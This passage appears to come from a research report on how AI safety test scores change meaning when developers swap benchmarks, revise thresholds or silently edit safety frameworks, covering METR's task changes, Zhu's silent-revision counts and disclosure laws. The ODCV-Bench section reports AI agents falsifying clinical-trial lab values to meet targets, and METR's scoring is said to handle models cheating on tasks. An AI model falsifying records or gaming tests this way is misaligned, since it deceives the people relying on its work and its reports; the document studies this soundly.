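Alder's next model, D, scores 29% on the new test, which corresponds to (29 + 4) / 0.6 = 55% on the old test. Someone who compared 29% with the 50% in B's system card would think Alder had cut harmful answers by two-fifths, when D did worse than B.

Alder can compare B and D directly because both took the new test, on which B scored 26% and D scored 29%. It needs the formula for models that never took the new test. If a model it has since withdrawn scored 52% on the old test, the formula predicts about 27% on the new one, which is also better than D's score.

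Thresholds need converting too. If Alder had promised to release only models that score below 50% on the old test, the equivalent limit on the new test would be 26%, and D would fail. If Alder kept the 50% limit from its framework, D would pass easily, and so would a model that would have scored 89% on the old test.

### What three anchors can't settle

The converted score of 55% looks more precise than it is. If each test has 500 requests, sampling error in D's score gives a 95% interval of about 48% to 62% on the old scale. The anchors' scores also contain error, which widens the interval to about 47% to 63%. Alder's best guess is that D is worse than B, but it can't be confident because B's 50% falls inside that interval. With 5,000 requests per test, the interval would shrink to about 52% to 58%.

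More requests won't help if the relationship isn't a straight line. The formula predicts that a model with a 5% rate on the old test would score −1% on the new one, which is impossible. The line must bend somewhere below A's scores, but three anchors between 40% and 60% can't show where. This matters for safety tests because developers usually hope to compare models with rates close to zero.

Adding more anchors doesn't help once the old test is saturated. The five models with perfect scores on OpenAI's old questions about violent crime got very different scores on the Production Benchmarks, so an old score of 100% can't be converted to a particular new score.

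The anchors also have to resemble the models whose scores they convert. In North Carolina, researchers linked the state's mathematics test to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national survey of what students know. The link worked well for the state as a whole, but they had to adjust it by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. The National Research Council points out that testing more students doesn't reduce this kind of bias.

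Families of AI models may differ more than groups of students do. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the same change of set-up made Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less. A formula based on one company's models could be wrong even about the direction of the change for another company's models.

### Tests of different things

Linear equating produces a formula for any two columns of numbers, even unrelated ones. Alder could measure how tall its models' names are printed on a leaderboard and match the average and spread of those heights to the models' refusal rates, but the resulting formula would mean nothing. Mislevy (1992) cautioned in *Linking Educational Assessments* against believing that statistical methods can make all tests comparable.

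The correlation between two tests gives a rough idea of how accurately we can predict scores on one from scores on the other. If the correlation is r and we use a straight line to predict, the typical error is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the scores we are predicting.

| Pair of tests or abilities | Correlation | Typical error, as a share of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench | 0.89 | 46% |
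| Two mathematics tests for 13- and 14-year-olds in Virginia | 0.81 | 59% |
| Refusal strictness and truthfulness | 0.01 | Almost 100% |

The first and last correlations come from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. Even HarmBench and SORRY-Bench would give only a rough prediction for an individual model.

Equating can also get the direction of the relationship between two tests wrong. Models that do well on HarmBench tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, the test with harmless requests. Matching the two sets of scores by average and spread would still convert a high score on one into a high score on the other.

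Suppose Alder's old test used single, blunt requests and its new one uses long conversations. A, B and C had similar training, so they did about equally well or badly on both. D had extra training on blunt requests. If D scored 35% on the old test and 29% on the new one, the formula would still convert its 29% to 55%, because it relies on a relationship between the tests that held for the anchors but doesn't hold for D.

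Alder can check by running D on the old test. Virginia did something like this when it switched to a new school test in 1997. It used the previous year's results to predict how students would do, then compared the predictions with the actual scores. The two agreed closely for the state as a whole, but the agreement varied substantially from district to district. Virginia did not link the tests in some subjects because their content was too different.

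Developers can also keep some of the old questions in the new test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimate each question's difficulty separately, which puts models' scores on a common scale even if the models answered different questions. This works only if the questions measure the same ability.

### METR's change of tasks

METR had to compare an old and a new test in January 2026, when it changed the tasks it uses to estimate models' 50% time horizons. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR generally changed or removed tasks because they were confusingly described, badly scored or easy to cheat on.

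METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out the others because they were no longer available, needed a lot of work to run, or had never been near the frontier. Its comparison gives old and new estimates for seven models.

| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
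| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimates for the oldest models fell and those for newer ones rose, so AI progress looks faster on the new tasks even though none of the models changed. Opus 4.5's horizon is 34 times as long as that of the later GPT-4 model on the old tasks and 89 times as long on the new ones. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

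For the period since 2024, the estimated doubling time fell from 109 days with the old tasks to 89 with the new ones, which raises growth from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents tenfold growth as evidence that highly capable AI may arrive soon. The old tasks also support that rate, so the post's headline doesn't depend on the new ones, whereas a headline of seventeenfold growth would.

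Comparing estimates from different versions can reverse a ranking. On the old tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138. METR re-estimated GPT-5 at 214 minutes on the new tasks but did not re-estimate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the later model looks worse if its old estimate is compared with GPT-5's new one. The seven models in the table can be used to convert between versions. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of their estimates converts 173 minutes to about 230, with a 95% range from roughly 110 to 480. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was probably at least as good as GPT-5, but a conversion based on only seven models is very uncertain.

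METR also compared the full trends since 2019. It had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined their old estimates with new ones for the later models. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. The two trends share their earliest points, so this match is only limited evidence that the new tasks give the same trend. If METR had tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the new tasks and their estimates had fallen as GPT-4's did, the doubling time would have been shorter.

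METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so that it is now estimating a slightly different quantity. It considers this an acceptable tradeoff for a better set of tasks. In examiners' terms, the two versions are therefore at best calibrated, not equated.

### Changing one thing at a time

METR changed its testing software along with the tasks, so either change could have moved the estimates. To separate the two effects, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both the old and the new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old software. GPT-4o's horizon, for example, was 9.2 minutes in the old software and 6.0 in the new. METR then ran three models on the new tasks in both and found only very minor differences. It concluded that most of the changes in the estimates came from the tasks and from random variation between runs.

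NAEP shows what can happen without this kind of check. In 1984 the people who ran it made several changes to how they measured reading. The 1986 results then showed large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds, and it took years to work out that these came largely from the test. According to the National Research Council, a series of studies found a number of very small effects, none of which could have caused the drop alone, but which together made a substantial difference.

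### The March correction

METR revised its estimates again on March 3, this time without changing any tasks. To find a model's horizon, it fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The probability of success on a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the old calculation mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves. This made every curve too shallow, which raised the estimates for strong models and lowered those for weak ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

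A correction like this is much easier to handle than new tasks. METR already had the results of every attempt, so it could recalculate every model's estimate without running the models again. But anyone who compares a new model's corrected estimate with an older model's uncorrected one will probably understate the improvement.

Near the limit of what the tasks can measure, a model that does better on easy tasks can get a lower estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. If it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, METR could have fitted a steeper curve, and the model's estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. The scoring rule can change the estimate even more, as METR's treatment of cheating did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

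METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. About 15% of its tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just very good at a few of them. If METR had used earlier models as anchors to convert horizons on all tasks to horizons on private tasks, it would have predicted almost no change for Opus 4.6 and been wrong by about 40%. Conversions are least reliable for models that are better than all the anchors, and those are usually the models people most want to assess.

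METR keeps the estimates from both sets of tasks on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it measures new models. This is in line with *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 11* (2026), part of the testing field's main handbook, which calls it essential to document how testing programs produce their scores and relate them to other programs' scores. METR will probably need to link its results to those from a new set of tasks soon, since its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated. Errors build up when each version is linked only to the one before it, so running a few of the same models on every version would help.

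### Anchor models that change

An anchor model is useful only if the same version is run on both tests. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card that its scores for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the scores published at launch. Such scores help a customer decide whether to switch today, but they are less suitable for linking tests, because a difference between an earlier model's scores on two cards could come from a change in the model, a change in the test or chance.

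Versions of a model with the same name can score very differently. On OpenAI's mental-health questions, the October version of GPT-5 scored more than three times as high as the August one. A developer that used "GPT-5" as an anchor between an old and a new test without giving the date could pick whichever version gave the conversion it preferred. It could avoid this by keeping the launch version and testing it alongside the current one.

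Outsiders can sometimes detect such changes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ask a model a chosen set of questions and compare its answers with ones they collected earlier. Even an unchanged model's answers vary, so they first measure how often its answers to the same question differ.

OpenAI handled one change of test well. When it replaced its StrongReject jailbreak test with adaptive conversations, it ran GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on the new test, so readers can compare these three models without any conversion. OpenAI found a large improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and a smaller one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. To include an older model, readers would need either its score on the new test or enough models with scores on both tests to convert its old score.

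### Old and new models on the same 40 scenarios

Developers can avoid having to link scores from two tests by running old and new models on the same test. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) did this for nine model families in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. Their benchmark, ODCV-Bench, gives a model a job with a performance target and an opportunity to meet it dishonestly.

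In one scenario, the model recruits patients for a clinical trial and has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day. Only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. Minimax-M2.7 wrote that the other 25 patients' laboratory results "might be data entry errors" and replaced them with values that qualified. Each of the 40 scenarios has two versions, one that orders the model to reach the target and one that only puts pressure on it. Four AI models graded the runs from 0 to 5, but none graded its own runs. A median score of 3 or more counted as misconduct.

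| Family | Versions | Old model | New model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 |
| GPT | 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 |
| GLM | 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 |
| Minimax M | 2 → 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 |
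| Qwen, large | 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 |

Misconduct fell in five model families and rose in four, but most of these changes could be chance. Each model had only about 80 runs, and the fall for Claude Opus is a difference of one run. Only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than sampling error. Average severity clearly fell for GLM, Minimax and Gemini Pro, although the share of runs with misconduct did not clearly fall. The study is good evidence that a newer model can be less safe than the one it replaces, but weak evidence about how often this happens.

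The Grok result seems to conflict with xAI's claim that Grok 4.20 was "significantly more honest", which xAI made after comparing its score on a modified MASK with Grok 4's old score. The findings could both be right, since lying to a customer on instructions is different from falsifying records to meet a target. But Li and colleagues' comparison is easier to trust because they kept the test the same.

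Li and colleagues intend the benchmark for comparing versions of a model, not for estimating how often agents misbehave in real use. No human checked the AI graders' verdicts. The scenarios are public, so later models may have been trained on them. That possibility would make a future improvement less convincing than the increases for Grok and GPT.

### Links that go out of date

A link between two tests can be accurate when a developer makes it and wrong a year later. The National Research Council describes this in Kentucky and North Carolina, where scores improved somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP. Schools had a reason to teach what the state test covered, but nothing depended on their NAEP results. The state test in effect became easier for each new group of students, while NAEP stayed about as hard. A formula linking the two tests in the early years would therefore overestimate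 how well later students would do on NAEP.

The same thing could easily happen to Alder. Once it adopts the new test, its engineers will probably start fixing the failures the test reveals. Suppose a later model, F, scores 20% on the new test. The formula converts this to 40% on the old one, which would give F the same score as A, the best of the anchors. But if the engineers concentrated on the kinds of requests in the new test, F might score 48% if it took the old one.

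Alder would discover this only if it still ran the old test occasionally. It doesn't need to publish the old score as a headline result, and if the old questions have leaked, it may have to write new ones to the same specification. The researchers who linked the eight reading tests in the 1970s had less control over their tests than Alder does, and publishers had changed the tests by the time the conversion tables were released, so the tables were already obsolete.

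## Do developers disclose changes to their tests and thresholds?

Readers could follow METR's change of tasks because METR reported what it had changed and kept the old estimates next to the new ones. AI developers are usually less thorough. Most publish some account when they revise their safety frameworks, but those accounts clearly identify only about a third of the material changes. There is much less evidence about changes to the tests in system cards, because no published study seems to have tracked them from one card to the next.

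### Counting silent revisions

For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with any explanations they published for their revisions. Seven of the developers had issued more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments, including new ones, across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

A commitment here is anything the developer undertakes to do, whether it writes "must" or only "may". A change to a commitment is material, rather than just rewording, if it alters what the commitment covers, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how binding it is, what the developer will publish, or what follows from a result.

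For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone reading only the developer's own account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. There are three possible answers.

- The change is announced if the reader would learn both. Meta used to promise not to release a model it rated "high" risk, and now it may release one with sufficient safeguards. Its change log says that the measure went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."
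- The change is partially announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. Its change log mentions only "adjusting the update cadence".
- The change is silent if the account doesn't identify it at all. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. In the next version, only a discretionary clause on outside testing remained, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's change log mentions this.

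The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways, depending on how to treat partial announcements:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Developers published accounts for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and made 118 silently. The strict rate of undisclosed changes, which counts partially announced changes as undisclosed, is 64% (252 of 392). The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30% (118 of 392).

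| Revision | Words in the account | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 → 2.0 | 4,710 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 → 3.0 | 14,274 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% |
| OpenAI Beta → 2 | 1,971 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 → 3.0 | 863 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 → 3.1 | 358 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% |
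| Meta 1.1 → 2 | 1,353 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% |
| Microsoft 1 → 2026 | 291 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% |
| Naver 2024 → 2.0 | 2,139 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% |

The other four pairs are all xAI's. Zhu found no account of any of those revisions, so the rates exclude them, although they contained 88 material changes, including the removal of the MASK limit. Counting all 88 as unannounced would raise the strict rate to 71%, so leaving xAI out makes the industry's disclosure look somewhat better than it is.

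The rate also depends on how finely the framework is divided. If an account describes three related changes in one vague sentence, counting them separately gives three unannounced changes instead of one. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the framework, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

### Long explanations and marked-up copies

A longer explanation doesn't necessarily disclose more of what changed. Anthropic published over 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy and explained at length why it had given up its promise to pause. But it did not mention 27 of the 86 changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind covered a later revision in 358 words and had the lowest strict rate of the eight.

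Accounts with more separate items tended to identify more of the changes, but eight pairs are too few to be confident about this. Microsoft's account and Google DeepMind's short one had the highest and lowest strict rates, though both had six items.

A more reliable solution is a redline, a copy of the new text that marks every insertion and deletion. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest revision Zhu traced. Zhu checked one of them, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that it marked all five material changes. Two of those changes would have counted as unannounced on the strict measure if Anthropic had published only its written summaries.

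Even with a redline, readers have to work out which changes matter and how. Six of the 15 marked passages in this one were editorial, such as a new date. For two of the five material changes, Anthropic did not say publicly whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker.

### More weakening than strengthening

Zhu found that 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, or 75%, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That share falls to about 48% if we also count the 173 new commitments as material changes. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the 75% to 70%.

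These percentages don't measure whether a framework became weaker overall, because a trivial promise counts as much as a promise not to release a dangerous model. Some weakenings may also have been sensible corrections.

Developers were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, developers did not announce 130 of 187 weakenings (70%), compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). If the changes were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but they aren't independent because many come from the same revision.

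The gap nearly disappears on the lenient measure, which counts any mention of a change's subject as disclosure. By that measure, developers were silent about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. But they were less likely to make clear that they had loosened a test or threshold than that they had tightened one. For example, when Google DeepMind removed the number from its AI-research threshold, it announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

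The gap between weakenings and strengthenings also depends heavily on Google DeepMind. In its two revisions, all 23 weakenings but only 6 of 17 strengthenings went unannounced on the strict measure. Among the other developers, 65% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings went unannounced, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhu reports that weakenings were less visible in seven of the eight pairs, but several of those pairs had only two or four strengthenings. The evidence that most accounts are incomplete is much stronger than the evidence that developers in general play down their weakenings.

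Even a clear gap would not show that anyone meant to hide something, because the people who write a change log may be more interested in describing the new procedures they worked on. Zhu defines silence as a property of the published record and draws no conclusion about motive.

### How far to trust the counts

A Claude model helped with the first round of coding, and other runs and versions of Claude checked the results. Zhu, who wrote the coding rules and knew the hypothesis, settled the disagreements. No other human coded the changes independently. Anthropic makes Claude, and its frameworks account for 165 of the 392 changes, so a repeat of the work by people, or at least by another company's model, would be useful.

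The model coders agreed very well on which changes were material and whether a commitment had become weaker, but much less well on whether a change was announced or only partially announced. After re-examining disputed cases, Zhu moved many changes from silent to partially announced. This cut the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes as unannounced, from 53% to 30%. The strict rate counts both kinds, so it fell only from 67% to 64%. The 64% figure is therefore safer to quote, with the caveat that about half of those changes got at least a vague mention.

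Zhu also did not study how well banks or drug companies describe revisions to their own safety rules, so we can't tell from the 64% whether AI developers are unusually bad at it.

### Frameworks that were scored and then replaced

Stelling and colleagues graded the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025. Two developers, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues compared the versions. xAI promised in its draft to notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances, but wrote "we may notify" in the final version. Google DeepMind replaced three named internal councils that would review decisions with an "appropriate governance function". Both developers lost marks for changes like these. Stelling and colleagues argue that without change logs and reasons for the changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer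 has learned something or lowered its standards.

Their grades can quickly become outdated. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced two months after the study appeared. By July 2026, six of the twelve developers had published new versions of their frameworks. Anyone who quotes one of these scores should therefore say which version it applies to, as Zhu recommends.

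Stelling and colleagues also found that no developer scored above 10% for setting numerical standards for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. It is hard to tell when a developer has relaxed a standard it never stated precisely. A silent revision rate omits such cases because it includes only changes to what the developer wrote down.

Magic, a company that makes AI coding tools, says in its framework that it may raise its thresholds and change its benchmarks with its board's approval. This at least warns readers that both may change, and it stops a product team from changing them alone. But board approval is not the same as disclosure, and readers told that a Magic model is below the company's threshold still need to know which benchmark and threshold Magic used.

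Magic also changed part of its framework without changing the version number. The framework uses a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, as a trigger. According to Zhu, Magic replaced the scores on which it had based that figure less than three weeks after the framework's date, using scores from newer models and a different evaluation window. Zhu did not count this as a material change. But LiveCodeBench gains new problems over time, so 50% may be harder to reach on one period's problems than on another's.

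Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same name or address. Most of the changes were trivial, such as corrected spelling, but Meta removed a few words from the scope of its framework, so the framework no longer covered models that merely match the most advanced ones. Meta labeled both documents "version 1.1".

### Test changes in system cards

The studies by Zhu and by Stelling and colleagues both left out system cards, because these describe what a developer did with one model at one time and contain no ongoing commitments. That is reasonable for studies of commitments, but most of the substitutions that affect safety scores happen in system cards, so we can learn little from the 64% figure about how often developers disclose them.

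Zhu's three categories also work well for system cards. OpenAI announced that it was replacing StrongReject, its old jailbreak test, and explained why. xAI made a partial announcement when it said it had used "a modified version" of MASK but didn't say how the test had changed. xAI later omitted its two agent tests, AgentHarm and AgentDojo, which would probably count as a silent change.

These examples don't show how often developers disclose changes, because they were among the most striking cases and not a random sample. A proper study would list every test in each developer's cards, check whether the developer kept, altered or dropped it in the next card, and record what readers were told. This would be harder than comparing frameworks, because a test can change while its description stays the same. If Alder adds harder exercises to its practice networks and keeps the old name, comparing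 the two cards word for word won't reveal the change.

Cards can also contain thresholds that are not in the framework, such as the one for critical failures in Anthropic's virus-reconstruction trial. Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 card that it had lowered this threshold, but someone who followed only the framework could have missed the change.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

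Even when a developer discloses every change to a test, readers may still not know which version of a model the developer tested, because a model can change after release while keeping the same name. The developer can retrain it, alter its system prompt, replace its filters or send some requests to a different model.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API, which lets other software use the models. They asked whether an outsider could tell if the model a company is serving is the one described in its safety report.

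| What the company does | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned models | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Publishes which exact version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested in the safety report | 1 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can choose a dated version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card does not state which dated version produced the results. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in 19 months, so a safety score reported under that name could belong to any of them.

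Only Anthropic names the version it tested. It reports testing the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. However, as with Opus 4.6, some of its dangerous-capability results are the highest from several internal versions, including ones with the safeguards removed, so not every reported result describes the model customers use.

The zero in the last row means that outsiders have to take each company's word that the model it served is the one it tested. It isn't evidence that any company served a different model. One researcher scored the companies using only public information, and a co-author later checked the evidence but did not score them independently.

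Some companies that host other developers' models have solved part of the problem. Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator who records the code can later confirm that the files haven't changed. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which can affect the model's answers. Developers of closed models would probably find a full check harder to provide, because their products also include filters and instructions that they want to keep private.

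Outsiders could instead test the served model for changes in its behavior. But six of the nine companies' terms of service restrict benchmarking or competing uses in ways that may discourage this. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who run such tests in good faith. They also want developers to log changes to components such as filters, update their documents when a model's behavior drifts, and repeat the safety evaluation when its capabilities change substantially.

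### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a framework if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), they must review the framework at least once a year, and if they make a "material modification", they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes.

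This duty covers changes to the framework, not to every test. If Alder promises in its framework to add safeguards for any model that solves 50% of the practice networks, raising the figure to 70% modifies the framework. If Alder promises only "appropriate cyber evaluations" there and the 50% appears in a system card, it can change the figure without triggering the duty. A developer with a precise framework therefore has more to disclose than one with a vague framework. During the 30 days, Alder could also release a model under the new threshold before the public learns of the change.

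A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators addressed objections to the bill by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Without audits, outsiders have to find most problems by reading what the developer publishes.

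xAI removed the MASK limit from its framework about six months after SB 53 took effect, and Zhu found no published account of that revision. This doesn't prove that xAI broke the law, which may not cover the company, and a justification might exist somewhere Zhu did not find it. But it would be a strange reading of "material" that left out the removal of a numerical release condition.

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow a Code of Practice to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to Zhu, a developer that signs the Code must assess its framework at least every twelve months, attach a changelog to each update stating how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The Code is optional, and developers may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's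 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission could begin enforcing the Act's obligations for these models in August 2026.

The European requirement to describe how a framework changed goes further than California's requirement to justify the change. It also gives a regulator both versions to compare. But a developer could still write that it had "updated its evaluation procedures" without identifying which commitments changed. And sending an update to the AI Office doesn't by itself inform the public.

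So far there is no sign that these duties have made accounts more complete. The strict rate was 60% for the three pairs that developers completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five they completed afterwards. We can't infer anything about the law's effect from an increase based on so few revisions by different companies, but a large improvement would probably have been visible.

### Justifying a revision and listing the changes

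Suppose Alder revises its framework and publishes this explanation: "We now test our models twice as often, and we have updated our threshold to reflect what we have learned about real attacks." This offers some justification for the changes, and it may be true, but it doesn't list them. A list would look like this:

| Commitment | Old version | New version | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often Alder tests its models | Every six months | Every three months | Stronger |
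| Score that requires extra safeguards | 50% | 70% | Weaker |
| Whether an outside firm repeats the tests | It "will" | It "may" | Weaker |

In its explanation, Alder discloses the first change, partly discloses the second and omits the third, so its strict rate is 67% and its lenient rate 33%, close to the real averages. Someone who read only the explanation would probably think Alder had become more careful, but the table shows that two of the three changes made it less careful.

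Zhu argues that the law should require such a list, showing whether each change makes the framework stricter or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. The strongest reason is that people use frameworks to hold developers to their word. If the outside firm never repeated the tests, an auditor who checked Alder's conduct against the current version would find nothing wrong, because under that version the firm only "may" repeat them. The list would also take Alder little work, since its staff have both versions and know what they meant to change.

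In a separate compliance document, Anthropic already voluntarily promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. But Zhu could no longer find the three earlier versions on the site that hosts the document, so readers can't check the changelog against them. A rule requiring developers to list changes would also need to require them to keep old versions available.

Zhu's results suggest that disagreement over which changes are important enough to list is manageable, because the model coders' classifications of changes as material nearly always matched when they were given written rules. A regulator could publish similar rules. Developers might still comply in a way that hides important changes, for instance by publishing a redline that marks every minor edit and leaving readers to search for a changed threshold. Requiring a short list of material changes alongside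 the redline would make this harder.

A more serious worry is that a duty to list each weakened promise would give developers a reason to make fewer and vaguer promises, or to put them in documents that the duty doesn't cover. In version 3.0, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into its compliance document, and the account of the revision did not connect the commitments to that document. A law could reduce this problem by covering companion documents and setting a minimum for what a framework must specify, but a disclosure rule can't make a developer promise more than it wants to.

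Developers also need to be able to revise their frameworks. METR expects them to do so as they learn more about the risks and improve their tests. A company might keep a badly chosen threshold to avoid the embarrassment of having a sensible correction listed as "weaker". Publishing the justification next to each item would address this better than leaving out the list. If Alder raised its threshold because its old exercises were much easier than real attacks, it could say so in the row for that change, and readers could ask why the same revision made the outside check optional.

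## When does a change of test weaken a safety claim, and when does it strengthen one?

Readers of Alder's list would learn that the score that triggers extra safeguards had risen from 50% to 70%, but not how much less they should trust the words "low risk of cyber misuse". To judge that, they need to know roughly how often a dangerous model would pass the test before and after the change.

### The likelihood ratio

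A pass is good evidence of safety if safe models usually pass and dangerous ones rarely do. If both pass equally often, it is worthless. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = probability that a safe model passes / probability that a dangerous model passes

A reader who expresses her confidence as odds can multiply it by this ratio:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

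Suppose 95% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones would pass Alder's old test, so the ratio is 9.5. A reader who thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous starts with odds of 1 to 1. After a pass, her odds are 9.5 to 1, so she is about 90% confident (9.5/10.5) that the model is safe. The table shows how the same reader's confidence changes in four other cases.

| What the reader learns | Probability if safe | Probability if dangerous | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the model is safe |
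|---|---|---|---|---|
| It passed the strong old test | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 90% |
| It passed a weaker replacement | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 62% |
| It failed the strong old test and passed the weaker replacement | 0.049 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 8% |
| It passed a saturated test | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 51% |
| It passed a harder replacement for the saturated test | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 80% |

If the model failed the old, stronger test before it passed the new, weaker one, the reader's confidence that it is safe should be 8%, not 62%. A safe model has a 0.05 chance of failing the old test and a 0.98 chance of passing the new one, which multiply to 0.049. For a dangerous model, the product is 0.90 × 0.60, or 0.54. Multiplying assumes that the two tests err independently, but the answer stays between about 5% and 9% however much their errors overlap, because safe models so rarely fail the old test.

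Replacing the saturated test with the harder one is an improvement because a pass on the harder test raises the reader's confidence that a model is safe from 50% to 80%, while a pass on the saturated test barely changes it. However, fewer safe models pass the harder test, so Alder will sometimes delay a model that was safe.

Even odds keep the arithmetic simple, but many readers will start out more confident that the model is safe. Someone who starts at 95% ends up at 99.4% after a pass on the strong test and 96.9% after a pass on the weak one. The remaining chance of danger is 3.1% after the weak test, about five times the 0.6% that remains after the strong one.

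All these probabilities are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. The chance that a dangerous model would pass is especially hard, because developers have few models that they know to be dangerous. Alder could partly address this by testing versions that it has deliberately made unsafe. If it removes a model's refusals and the model still passes the safeguard test, the test is weak. Real models also don't divide neatly into safe and dangerous. Still, a rough estimate is often enough to tell which of two tests gives stronger evidence.

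### Did the developer know the result before it changed the test?

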